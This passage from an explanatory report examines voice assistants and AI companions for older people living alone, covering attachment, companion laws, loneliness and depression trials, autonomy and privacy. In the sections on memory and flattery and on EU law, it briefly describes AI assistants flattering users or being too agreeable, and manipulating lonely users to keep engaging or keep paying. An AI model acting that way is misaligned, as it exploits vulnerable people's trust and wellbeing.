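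Sparrow and Sparrow suggest asking well-informed older people whether they would choose robots over other realistic kinds of care, a test that doesn't require settling the philosophical questions. They insist that the alternative must not be "no carers". Bang's preference does not meet this condition, because she spent hours alone staring at the ceiling before the doll arrived.

### Companions that do not pretend to be human

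Designers could avoid much of this objection by making companions that are openly artificial, and a recent study appears to show that older people prefer them. Yow Wei Quin and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design published the study, *Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots*, in *Innovation in Aging*. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, 140 people aged 60 to 89 each had one session with Ami Chat, an LLM-based voice chatbot with a cartoon woman as its face. They then rated it and said whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life.

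People were keener to use Ami Chat if they felt confident using it, found it authentic and felt that the conversation was close, like one with a friend. Once the researchers accounted for this closeness, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like were less keen to use it. Yow concluded that older people may value good conversation from a chatbot without wanting it to pass as a person.

Asian Scientist Magazine's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) overstates the result. All participants used the same chatbot, Ami Chat, so nobody chose between a human-like chatbot and an openly artificial one. The finding also compares people who felt equally close to Ami Chat. If seeming human helps people feel close to a chatbot, a more human-like one could still be more popular overall.

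An earlier test by the same laboratory has the same limitation. Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, had 32 people talk to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. Perceived human likeness predicted less interest in using it (β = −0.65), while the quality of the social interaction predicted more (β = 1.30). If these coefficients are standardised, a value above 1 means the predictors are correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to interpret.

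Rüth and Eifler (2026) varied the chatbots' design in an experiment and found instead that potential users were slightly more willing to use social chatbots with a more human-like appearance. The Singapore study did not vary the design, so it is weak evidence that older people reject human-like companions. It does suggest that a chatbot can be good company without pretending to be a person, which makes the pretence hard to justify.

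### Memory, initiative and flattery

LLM-based assistants could create stronger attachments than the speakers in the British housing scheme, partly because they can remember what users tell them. A command-based assistant treats a user much the same after years as it did on the first day, but one that remembers her sister's name and her bad knee can seem to know her. It also becomes harder to replace, because she would have to tell a new one everything again.

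In *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) tested a voice companion that collects a person's memories and brings them up in later conversations. In a single session, 20 older people found it enjoyable and trustworthy, and liked being able to see and change what it had stored. They also asked what would happen to their memories when either they or MeBo was gone.

Another reason is that the device can start a conversation. Kim Choong-ki said it made a big difference that his doll "talks to you first". An assistant that asks about yesterday's hospital visit makes its owner feel that someone has been thinking about them. This could comfort a person whom nobody else has asked, but a company could use the same technique simply to keep them talking.

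Language models can learn to flatter because companies train them to favour the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Li and colleagues note that this can make a model more supportive but also too agreeable. If a woman complains that her daughter never rings, a friend might remind her that the daughter works nights, while an assistant might just agree that she deserves better. After a year of this, she could find her friends harder to talk to.

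These effects are plausible, but nobody has shown them in older people who live alone with a voice assistant. The closest evidence comes from interviews about chatbots that people mostly used by typing. In *Designing with Tensions*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults aged 50 to 77, six of them living alone, who used chatbots for emotional support. Many turned to the chatbots late at night, when friends were asleep, or because they did not want to burden their families. One man liked that AI "doesn't tell you you're a lousy person".

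A 76-year-old woman who lived alone and used AI several times a month said she would be "in a breakdown" if AI were her only option and it refused to help her any more. Her remark was about an imagined situation, but it suggests that someone can depend on a chatbot emotionally without using it often.

Some participants felt rejected when a chatbot suggested that they turn to friends or other sources of support instead. This is a problem for designers, because such suggestions are meant to prevent dependence and get people better help. Participants accepted some limits but wanted a say in whether the conversation continued. An assistant could suggest ringing a friend and still offer to keep listening.

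### When the company changes or ends the product

An assistant's personality can change overnight, which rarely happens with a friend. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) points out that companies can alter an AI companion's behaviour, remove features without warning or shut it down. Owners who switch a Google speaker to Gemini already experience a mild form of this, since they cannot switch back.

The best-known cases of emotional dependence involve chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app, after its maker removed erotic roleplay. The posts expressed more sadness and loss than posts about OpenAI replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5. In another study by the same researchers, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a voice assistant or any other technology they were asked about, but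 less than a pet. Neither study focused on older people, and the second asked users only to imagine the loss.

Other people may not take grief over a voice assistant seriously. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) uses the term disenfranchised grief for mourning that society does not recognise. Neighbours may bring food to a woman whose husband has died, but if her assistant stops working, her son may offer to order another one, and she may be too embarrassed to say that this does not help.

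Companies and care services can make the loss easier. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research on an abrupt product shutdown that burdened families emotionally and technically. The research recommends telling people in advance, helping them say goodbye and preserving some continuity. For a voice companion, this could mean letting the owner keep a copy of her stored stories. A welfare centre that lends dolls for three months should also decide beforehand what it will do when someone like Jin cannot give hers back.

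### Laws on companion products

New York has regulated AI companions since November 5, 2025. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* adds that operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties.

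According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state's law defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up conversations about personal matters. A command-based voice assistant does none of these things. Alexa+ keeps the context of conversations that can last days, but to be covered it would probably also have to ask users unprompted how they feel. A talking doll like Hyodol would fit the definition much better.

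California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The law exempts stand-alone speakers with voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor give replies likely to provoke an emotional response. The old Alexa should qualify, but an LLM-based assistant that remembers its owner and comforts her might not.

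Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban can apply to any voice assistant, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion, but only if the assistant substantially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant would not break this rule by keeping a lonely man company, but it might if it begged him not to cancel his subscription and so led him to spend money he needed for heating.

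The notices required by the two American state laws are meant to keep users from believing that the assistant is human, but few of the older people in these studies seem to have believed that. Jack knew that his speaker was a machine and still said he would be lost without it. A daily reminder would not have changed how he felt, and neither law requires a company to help people like him when it withdraws the product.

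## Effects on loneliness and depression

People can enjoy a voice assistant's company, and even grow attached to it, without becoming less lonely. To find out whether an assistant reduces loneliness, researchers need to survey people before and after they use one, and give the same surveys to similar people who have never had one. Many studies have surveyed users before and after, but very few have included a comparison group.

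### The two questionnaires

Most of these studies use the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions about how often a person has feelings such as lacking companionship or having no one to turn to. Each answer scores from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals run from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean more loneliness. About half of the questions ask about feeling connected to others, so researchers reverse the scores for those. Shorter versions have three or eight questions.

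The loneliness scale asks about relationships with people, so it is not well suited to measuring the effects of voice assistants. Chen and Spaulding (2025), in *The Impact of AI-Powered Alexa Assistant on Loneliness in Homebound Older Adults*, warn that it may miss relief that comes from an AI companion. The scale could also exaggerate that relief. A woman who now counts Alexa as company may say that she seldom lacks companionship, which will lower her score even if she sees her daughter no more often than before. Whether she is actually less lonely depends on whether Alexa is the kind of company she wanted.

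Studies usually measure depression with the short form of the Geriatric Depression Scale, which has 15 yes-or-no questions. Each answer that suggests depression scores one point, so totals run from 0 to 15. A high score is a reason for a doctor to look further, not a diagnosis. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, treated 10 or more as a sign of high risk. A person's score also varies slightly by chance. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, cite an estimate that it must change by nearly two points to be distinguished from measurement error with only 67 percent confidence.

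### Why scores can improve without the speaker's help

Suppose a woman scores 50 on a loneliness scale in January, gets a smart speaker and scores 45 in July, where a lower score means less loneliness. The speaker may have helped her, but other things may have too. In summer, her neighbours are out in their gardens. A researcher has visited her to set up the speaker and phoned to ask how she is, which may be more interest than anyone else has shown in her for months. The speaker is still new, and she enjoys finding out what it can do. She also knows what the researcher hopes to hear, which may affect her answers.

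People recover from bad spells, too. Some join a programme when they feel at their worst, perhaps after a bereavement or an operation, and would feel better six months later anyway. Statisticians call the general pattern regression to the mean: people who score unusually high on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next. If r is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions, then

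expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Suppose, using invented figures, that older people score 40 on average, that the correlation (r) between their first and second scores is 0.7, and that a programme recruits people who average 50. The recruits' expected second score is 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 47, a fall of three points even if the programme has no effect.

A comparison group lets researchers separate the effects of a voice assistant on loneliness and depression from those of the seasons, natural recovery and the researchers' own visits, as long as they visit both groups equally often.

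### Two meta-analyses

Two reviews published in 2026 combined the results of many studies, and at first sight they disagree about loneliness.

Satake and colleagues found 17 studies of devices that converse with older people who have no cognitive impairment. Ten of the studies recruited only people living alone. Of the 17, nine tested robots, four tested voice assistants and the rest tested chatbots or animated characters on a screen. Most were very small, with a median of 18 people using the device.

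Too few studies had a usable comparison group, so Satake and colleagues pooled the changes among users alone. They divided each study's average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much the changes varied from person to person. Loneliness improved by 0.350 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.180 to 0.520) across ten studies, and depression by 0.464 (0.327 to 0.602) across nine. These gains are modest in everyday terms, with an average improvement of 1.3 points on the 15-point depression scale. None of the 17 studies had blinded assessment, in which the person recording the answers does not know who had the device.

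*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials, eight in all with 611 people, and compared the groups' scores at the end. It reports the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with negative values favouring the agents. For depression, the difference was −0.25 (−0.48 to −0.02), a small benefit. For loneliness, it was −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23), from three trials with 190 people, which is too imprecise to show whether the agents helped.

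Both reviews can be right because they measured different things. Satake and colleagues measured users' total improvement, whatever its cause, while Gou and colleagues measured only how much more users improved than the comparison group. If users' depression improves by 0.46 and the comparison group's by 0.21, the first method gives 0.46 and the second gives 0.25. The reviews cover different studies, so this subtraction proves nothing, but their results are what one would expect if nearly half of the improvement would have happened anyway.

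Gou and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support a significant effect on loneliness. That is fair, but it does not show that there is no effect, because their confidence interval includes both a very large benefit and serious harm. The interval is wide partly because of a cautious correction for having only three trials, which multiplies the standard error by about 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. Without the correction, the interval would run from about −1.54 to 0.20, which still includes zero.

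The eight trials also have little to do with smart speakers:

| What people used | Who took part | Country | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot leading cognitive training | People with mild cognitive impairment | South Korea | 135 |
| Cognitive training on a computer | Healthy older people | Spain | 142 |
| Social robot programme | People with dementia at day centres | South Korea | 66 |
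| Companion robot | People with dementia | New Zealand | 24 |
| PARO, a robot seal | People with dementia and chronic pain | Australia | 43 |
| PARO, in group sessions | People with mild dementia | Taiwan | 118 |
| Socially assistive robot | Care home residents | United Kingdom | 33 |
| Alexa routines | People living alone with chronic pain | United States | 50 |

The benefit for depression came mainly from cognitive training (g = −0.40, −0.62 to −0.19). The estimate for devices meant as company was close to zero (g = −0.07, −0.47 to 0.33). These intervals overlap, so the trials do not establish that training works better than company. But they give little reason to expect an Echo to relieve its owner's depression, since talking to Alexa is a different activity from doing memory exercises on a computer.

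### Alexa in the homes of people living alone

A team at the University of Nebraska carried out much of the most relevant research, including three of the four voice assistant studies in Satake and colleagues' review.

Jones, Hanus and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, gave an Amazon Echo to each of 16 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone in flats in an independent living community. For the first four weeks, participants had to speak to it at least five times a day, choosing from a list of 100 commands. For the next four weeks, they could use it as they liked. They averaged 18 exchanges a day in the first period and 10 in the second, so most seem to have found it worth talking to. The university paid for the study.

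Jones and colleagues measured loneliness at the start and after four weeks, and found that it fell. They were setting tasks and sending reminders during those weeks, and did not measure loneliness again after the more natural month that followed. They had no comparison group. Participants were not very lonely to begin with, and the researchers point out that some had plenty of opportunities for company in the building.

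Recordings show that participants wished Alexa good morning, told it they were going down for supper and, in one case, put it in charge of the cat. Loneliness fell more among those who greeted it more often, which Jones and colleagues take as a sign that treating the assistant as a person may help. But people who were lonelier at the start also greeted it more, and their loneliness had more room to fall, so initial loneliness could explain both the greetings and the improvement. The analysis also fitted six predictors to data from 16 people, which is far too many predictors for a dependable estimate.

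Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, report almost the same fall in loneliness among 15 people living alone over four weeks. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the age range, average age and number of women all match the earlier study, and removing one Black man from the earlier group would give it the same makeup as this one. Neither paper says that the participants are the same people. If they are, Satake and colleagues' pooled figure for loneliness probably counts most of them twice, though such small studies cannot have changed it much.

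Yan and colleagues also report that loneliness fell more among people who spent longer with Alexa (r = 0.46), while the number of words they spoke made no difference. The link with time was significant only on a one-sided test. Participants also averaged 49 minutes of interaction over the four weeks, or less than two minutes a day, which seems too little on its own to change how lonely someone feels.

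Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, compared a smart speaker with a smart display among 34 people living alone. Both groups agreed to follow Alexa routines for at least half an hour a day for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell overall, and fell more with the display. But everyone in the same building got the same device, so a friendlier building could explain the difference. The routines also included calls to people the participants already knew, which may have reduced loneliness more than activities with Alexa itself, such as riddles.

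Chen and Spaulding's study in Kansas was larger and reported a much bigger improvement. They gave an Echo Show to 105 homebound people receiving home care, and 78 remained in the study after six months. Homebound people may live with others, so the study is less specific to living alone.

| Study | People | Time between scores | Possible scores | Before | After | Fall as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
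| Jones and colleagues, 2021 | 16 | 4 weeks | 1–5 | 2.22 | 1.99 | 6% |
| Yan and colleagues | 15 | 4 weeks | 1–5 | 2.20 | 1.98 | 6% |
| Jones and colleagues, 2024 | 34 | 12 weeks | 1–4 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 7% |
| Chen and Spaulding | 105, then 78 | 6 months | 20–80 | 47.3 | 36.5 | 18% |

The Kansas participants started out lonelier, so they had more room to improve. But the study ran from December to August, and everyone answered first in winter and again in summer. Research assistants visited them at home, and nobody recorded how much they used the device. Chen and Spaulding acknowledge that the season or extra attention could have contributed to the improvement. They still suggest that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance schemes, consider including voice assistants in home care, but a pilot study without a comparison group is weak support for that recommendation.

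Echo users in Tang and colleagues' study also scored as less lonely, but nearly all said they felt no change in how connected they were. The same mismatch between scores and reported feelings could have occurred in any of the studies in the table.

### Studies that compared groups

Only one of Gou and colleagues' eight trials tested a voice assistant, and both of its randomised groups used Alexa. *Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, 2025) describes the 12-week trial of 50 people living alone with chronic pain, aged 79 on average. The standard group's routines consisted of a general greeting followed by a meditation, a game, music and jokes. The enhanced group's routines addressed participants by name and were tailored to where they had pain and which music and jokes they liked. The enhanced group started an average of 127 of a possible 168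 routines, compared with 101 in the standard group.

Gou and colleagues pooled this trial's loneliness and depression scores with those from trials of robots. But both groups in this trial used Alexa, so a difference between them could show only that personal routines work better than general ones. If Alexa reduced loneliness equally in both groups, the trial would show no effect.

*Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* (Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned 269 Americans with chronic pain and at least three other long-term conditions to three groups. One group got a Google smart display with ElderTree, a health programme with lessons about pain, exercise videos and online discussion. Another got ElderTree on a laptop, and the third got no device, only their usual care. Participants were 70 on average,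 and about 60 percent lived alone. A US government health agency paid for the trial.

After eight months, Landucci and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without ElderTree in any outcome for the sample as a whole, including loneliness and psychosocial quality of life, a measure that includes depression and anxiety. People with the smart display did no better than people with the laptop and used ElderTree on fewer days (19 versus 28 in the first four months). Dictation on the display was so poor that hardly anyone could use it for the discussion groups.

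This result is evidence against the idea that putting a voice-controlled device in someone's home is enough to make them less lonely. It is weaker evidence about whether conversation with a device reduces loneliness. ElderTree mainly targeted pain, the display used older command-based technology, and the main comparison combined the display and laptop groups. The trial also overlapped with the pandemic, and one participant said that people wanted to meet in person by then.

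Landucci and colleagues also summarise two studies that gave people speakers without randomising them. In one, published by Kim in *Frontiers in Digital Health* (2023), 170 older people used a health app and wearable devices for six months, and some also accepted a smart speaker. Changes in depression did not differ between those who accepted a speaker and those who declined one but had started with similar scores.

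In the largest study of its kind, published in *Technology in Society* (2022), Park and Kim gave smart speakers and training to 291 older Koreans living alone. Over two months, loneliness fell significantly among frequent users but not among occasional ones. Depression did not change significantly in either group.

Regression to the mean, rather than a benefit from more use, could explain why loneliness fell more among frequent users. Participants chose how much to use the speaker, and those who were lonelier at the start used it more, so their scores had more room to fall. The lack of change in depression is harder to dismiss, because novelty and attention should have improved those scores too.

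### Hyodol and ElliQ

Jung and colleagues studied 278 rural Koreans with a Hyodol doll. Their average age was 81, and 93 percent lived alone. After about six months, their average depression score fell from 6.69 to 5.05, and the number at high risk fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on the 20-to-80 scale, a slightly smaller drop than in the hypothetical example of a programme with no effect.

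Besides the doll, participants received home care and video interviews for assessment and counselling, and some also saw a psychiatrist. Jung and colleagues selected only people who wanted remote mental health care. They first questioned participants between December and March, then again between July and November. The doll's maker and a grant from the Korean health ministry supported the project. The researchers call the results preliminary and say that controlled trials must confirm them.

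Neither depression nor loneliness improved significantly among the 14 participants whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms. Their average score on a second depression questionnaire rose from 5.12 to 6.86. The group is too small to show that the doll does not help such people, but a care service should not offer it in place of treatment.

People who more often started a chat with the doll improved more. Depression scores fell by an average of 4.7 points among the 21 who chatted most and 1.0 among the 22 who chatted least. Talking may have helped, or people may talk more once they begin to feel better.

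The evidence on ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot that starts conversations, is even more limited. Neither meta-analysis includes a study of it. Jung and colleagues cite *ElliQ, an AI driven social robot to alleviate loneliness* (Broadbent and colleagues, 2024), but one of its authors, Dor Skuler, heads the company that makes the robot. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, but buyers have good reason to want an independent trial before paying for ElliQ as a remedy for loneliness.

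### LLM-based assistants

Almost none of this research tested the kind of assistant that companies now sell. Only one of the 17 studies Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model. That study, Wang and Li's comparison of ChatGPT with mindfulness, did not contribute to the pooled figures because it lacked the necessary averages. The Alexa studies all used the command-based version, and Landucci and colleagues say their display's technology predates language models.

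In *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, Zhang and Qin (2026) reviewed 32 studies published since 2020 and found that research on generative AI was newer and less mature than research on other talking devices. The Guangzhou survey covered LLM-based apps but collected responses only once.

The older results could understate both the benefits and the harms of LLM-based assistants. An assistant that can continue a conversation might relieve loneliness that one that stops after "good morning" could not. It might also be absorbing enough to replace some calls to friends, which an Echo from 2021 was unlikely to do.

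### Did anyone look for harm?

Satake and colleagues report that no study showed symptoms getting worse, but this refers to group averages. If ten people become a little less lonely and two become much lonelier, the average can still improve.

An assistant could also make people feel better while reducing their contact with others, and a loneliness score might miss that reduction. None of the 17 studies used a validated measure of social isolation. Jones and colleagues came closest in 2024 by asking people how much support they felt they had from others. The average rose slightly, from 5.44 to 5.65 out of 7, but this score doesn't measure how much contact people had.

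The published measures in the studies by Jones, Yan, Shade, Landucci, Chen and Spaulding, and Jung do not cover distress at losing the device. In some of these studies participants kept it, so there was no loss to observe. During Landucci and colleagues' trial, Google withdrew a function that ElderTree needed, which ended the programme early for eight people with smart displays. This was an unplanned opportunity to study the effects of losing it, but the researchers did not measure the participants' reactions.

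None of those studies measured over-reliance either, for instance by asking whether people still checked important answers or had given up a pendant alarm. Landucci and colleagues counted falls and hospital readmissions and found no difference between groups. They also found that psychosocial quality of life fell slightly among men who had ElderTree but not among men without it. The change was too small to matter much and may have arisen by chance, because they compared several subgroups, but it is still a reason for the next trial to check men separately.

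### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would recruit people who live alone and say they are lonely, and randomly assign each to one of three groups. The first would get an LLM-based assistant. The second would get a simple radio, since some of the comfort that Astell and Clayton's residents described came from having any voice in the room. The third would get a weekly call from a volunteer, so that a council could see whether it would do more good by spending its money on calls. Apart from those calls, all three groups should have the same number of visits, phone check-ins and offers of technical help.

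The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

To detect a difference of 0.25, the size that Gou and colleagues found for depression, a trial needs about 250 people per group. If a fifth of them drop out, it has to start with about 315 per group, or 945 across three groups. The three trials pooled for loneliness had 190 people in total.

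A study of these effects should last a year, so that the novelty wears off and the first and last interviews fall in the same season. Interviewers who do not know which group a person is in should ask the questions from the loneliness and depression scales at the start and after three, six and 12 months. Each time, participants should also keep a diary for a week, listing everyone they see or speak to.

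The trial should look for harm as carefully as for benefit. Researchers could ask about emotional dependence, note whether people still have their pill organisers and alarms, and have the assistant give a harmless wrong answer to see who checks it. Towards the end, volunteers could go without their assistant or radio for two weeks, with someone to ring if they find it hard. Anyone thinking of giving a lonely parent an assistant should know if volunteers miss it much more than the radio.

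Finally, somebody other than the manufacturer should pay for the trial and analyse the results. The manufacturer would still need to promise not to change the software for a year, or at least to disclose any changes. Otherwise, participants may end the year rating a different assistant from the one they started with.

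## Autonomy, independence and monitoring

An older woman could become less lonely with a voice assistant and still resent the way her son uses it to check on her. A loneliness score would not measure that resentment, which is about who makes the decisions in her home.

Independence means doing things without another person's help, while autonomy means deciding for oneself how to live. Control over the device is narrower and means being able to switch it off, change its settings and choose who sees its records. A voice assistant can strengthen one of these and weaken another.

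### Three cases

Suppose a woman with bad arthritis can stay at home only because her speaker runs her lights. The speaker makes her more independent, since she no longer needs a neighbour to come in at dusk. It also supports her autonomy, because she wants to live at home and now can. She depends on it heavily, but she still makes her own decisions. However, if her son holds the account, he has control over the speaker. He can rename the lamps or cancel the service from another city, and she may not know how to undo it. A lamp with a large remote control would still work if he did this or if the router broke.

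Suppose a healthy man of 80 has a speaker that his daughter has set up, without asking him, to check each morning that he is all right and to alert her if he doesn't answer. He still does everything for himself, so he is as independent as before. But his daughter has made a decision about his private life that was his to make. He could unplug the speaker, but that would probably lead to a worried phone call, so he has little real control either. The check-ins might save his life one day, which is a good reason for him to agree to them, but his daughter should still have asked him.

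The third case is a woman who has stopped making small decisions without asking her assistant. It tells her what to wear, what to have for lunch and whether to ring her sister. She needs nobody's help and can switch the assistant off whenever she likes, so she is independent and in control. Whether she has lost autonomy depends on why she asks. If she has never cared about lunch, leaving it to the assistant is her own choice. Her reliance is more worrying if she no longer feels able to choose, or follows suggestions that she dislikes. A friend could check for this by asking when she last turned down a suggestion.

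Researchers have collected little evidence on questions of autonomy. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* (Felber, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 156 papers from 2000 to 2020, mostly about sensors and robots. Ten of the 12 theoretical papers discussed autonomy, but only 30 of the 144 empirical ones did.

### Deciding with other people

Relational autonomy is the view that people decide for themselves through their relationships. A woman who works out whether to move house by talking to her sister, and then moves with her nephew's help, has still made the decision herself. Many people instead picture an autonomous person as someone who makes up her own mind and needs nobody, so that every favour she accepts makes her a little less autonomous.

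On this view, a person can accept help from a device or a relative without losing autonomy, as long as the help lets her do what she has chosen. Pradhan, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding entangled human-technology-world relations*, interviewed 24 people aged 65 to 83 who used voice assistants, 13 of them living alone. One man with dementia used to ignore the phone alarms for his daily injection. He, his partner and a trainer taught his service dog to fetch the medicine from a bathroom cupboard when Alexa said "Go get it" at half past eight. He relied on this help, but he seems to have chosen the arrangement himself.

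Relationships can also restrict people. Another participant set reminders from her own home on the Alexa in her husband's assisted living facility. Some helped him catch Georgetown basketball games, which he likes to watch but may forget. Others told him it was shower day. She called this "a way to nag him without being there with him". Only her account is available, so it is unclear whether he welcomes the shower reminders.

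When a relative reminds an older person in person, the older person can argue or ask to leave the task until tomorrow, and the relative can see their face. A voice assistant delivers the relative's reminder but does not send back the older person's reply. A relative who helps through a device therefore needs to give the older person another way to object, even just a regular phone call in which the relative asks whether they have any objections.

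Relational autonomy could give relatives an excuse to interfere, since a daughter can always claim that the family decides together. One safeguard is to ask whether the older person could refuse without losing anything else. If the man with the unwanted check-ins believes his daughter will visit less if he stops them, his agreement doesn't count for much. Felber and colleagues found that some older people accept technology to avoid burdening others. This can be a person's own considered reason or a sign that someone has made them feel like a burden.

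### What older people fear

In their review of conversational agents, An and colleagues found nine studies that recorded older people's concerns. Five described fears of depending on the agent. The fears of losing the ability to think, becoming inactive, losing human contact and being marked as old come mainly from three of the nine.

Santini and colleagues held focus groups about an on-screen character that would promote healthy ageing. Participants feared that it would take over their thinking and decisions. They also imagined asking it to do everything, even bring their slippers, and so becoming inactive and losing control of their lives. Some felt that needing it would mark them as old and unable to look after themselves.

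Chung and colleagues held focus groups with 25 people who lived alone. The participants worried that getting used to quick answers would make them less inclined to think critically and learn new things. In a pilot test by Chi and colleagues, older people enjoyed the company of a digital pet but worried that it would replace their contact with other people.

In all three studies, people described harms they feared, not harms they had experienced or researchers had observed. These fears can be reasonable, because people know their own habits. Someone who has noticed that she stopped doing mental arithmetic after buying a calculator, for example, has some basis for a prediction. But the fears don't show how often such harm occurs.

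An and colleagues also counted 36 studies that reported effects on people who had used an agent. Twenty-six found benefits, eight found no significant effect and two found harm. In one of the two that found harm, by Stara and colleagues, some people with dementia felt that the agent constantly reminded them that they were getting older, although they also thought it could make them more confident. This is similar to the fear of being marked as old, except that they were judging themselves. In the other study, Soubutts and colleagues observed that an Amazon Echo caused tension in families, for example when an older person's use of it disturbed everyone else, which would not happen to someone living alone.

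Four studies found that agents encouraged older people to walk more, which is some evidence against the fear that voice assistants make them less active. But coaching people to walk is different from doing household tasks for them. A speaker that turns off the lamp saves its owner a walk across the room, and a few weeks with a step counter would show whether people walk noticeably less as a result. The benefits of coaching also may not last. In one trial, people coached by an agent walked significantly more at first but not after 12 months.

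The fear of losing one's ability to think is harder to assess. The trials of reminders gave little sign of general mental decline, but remembering to take a tablet is a different skill from making a decision. The review also covers few, if any, assistants that could advise someone on decisions such as whether to ring her sister. Nobody yet knows how common the third case is, or whether people in it would find it hard to go back.

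Stigma can harm older people by putting them off useful help. In several studies, older people said that voice assistants would suit others who were frailer or more forgetful than they were. Someone who refuses voice-controlled lights for this reason may keep crossing a dark room to reach the switch.

### What a speaker can reveal

When an older adult lives alone, nearly every entry in a voice assistant's record of requests is about that person, so the record is something like a diary. In a shared home, the record mixes several people's habits.

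The times of requests to a voice assistant can reveal a person's routine, even without the words. If a woman asks for the weather whenever she gets up, her requests show when she wakes, and a question at three in the morning suggests that she could not sleep. If she always asks for the radio at seven and one day does not, she may be ill, away or just not in the mood for it. The words can reveal more, such as a worry about her memory or about money. Recordings also capture her tone of voice and any background sounds, including the voices of visitors who never agreed to be recorded.

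*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon saves Alexa requests by default to the account linked to the device. Anyone with the account password can review them and listen to the recordings, including any made when the speaker switched on by accident. That person could be a son who set up the speaker or a grandchild who uses the account for free delivery. Outside companies that make Alexa apps could get transcripts of what people said to those apps, but not the audio. Cuadra and colleagues could not establish exactly what Amazon's own staff can see.

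Some products report such patterns to relatives. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a system without cameras that alerts families when an older parent's routine changes. Its founder, Michael Nassirian, built it after his mother-in-law was hurt in a fall and told no one. His reason is easy to sympathise with, but she had chosen not to tell anyone, perhaps because she feared what her family would do next. A system like this makes that choice much harder. Leaving out cameras may not stop people feeling watched, since Felber and colleagues found that older people can feel "eyes watching" even where there are none.

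### Five people and a set of cards

Asking older people whether they worry about privacy can produce misleading answers. Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York and had used an Amazon Echo Show, a smart display, for at least five weeks. The interviews took place by phone or video call and lasted 52 to 130 minutes. The researchers used cards that described who might receive what information and on what conditions.

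The method comes from a theory called contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what it is and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a woman may be happy to tell her doctor about her bladder but very upset if her employer finds out.

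The table shows how many of the five thought it appropriate for each kind of information to go to Amazon's staff or contractors, and to their own doctor. Some were unsure or attached conditions.

| Information | Amazon | Their doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire from the doctor | 0 | 5 |
| Questions they had asked Alexa | 4 | 1 |
| A list of interests based on their use | 4 | 0 |
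| The times when they had used Alexa | 2 | 4 |

People would rather show their interests to Amazon than to their doctor, perhaps because they will have to face the doctor again. One 85-year-old woman asked about her doctor, "what if I'm on a dating site and I don't want him to know?" She had begun by saying that she did not care who found out what she said or did, yet the only data sharing she accepted without reservation was sending the health questionnaire to her doctor.

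The participants' tolerance of Amazon may also rest on a misunderstanding. None of them connected Amazon employees with the people who develop and monitor Alexa. They pictured warehouse staff, shop assistants or drivers, and one said the only Amazon she knew was "the ones that deliver packages to people's homes". Amazon logs the time of every use of the device, and three of the five participants thought it inappropriate for its staff to receive this information.

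One participant, aged 62, said good morning and good night to the display nearly every day, and had decorated it with white stones and a flower. She felt freer asking it questions than asking her family, because it did not judge her. But if a relative had set up the account, that relative could have read every question. In this study, the researchers held the accounts and had told participants what the research team could see.

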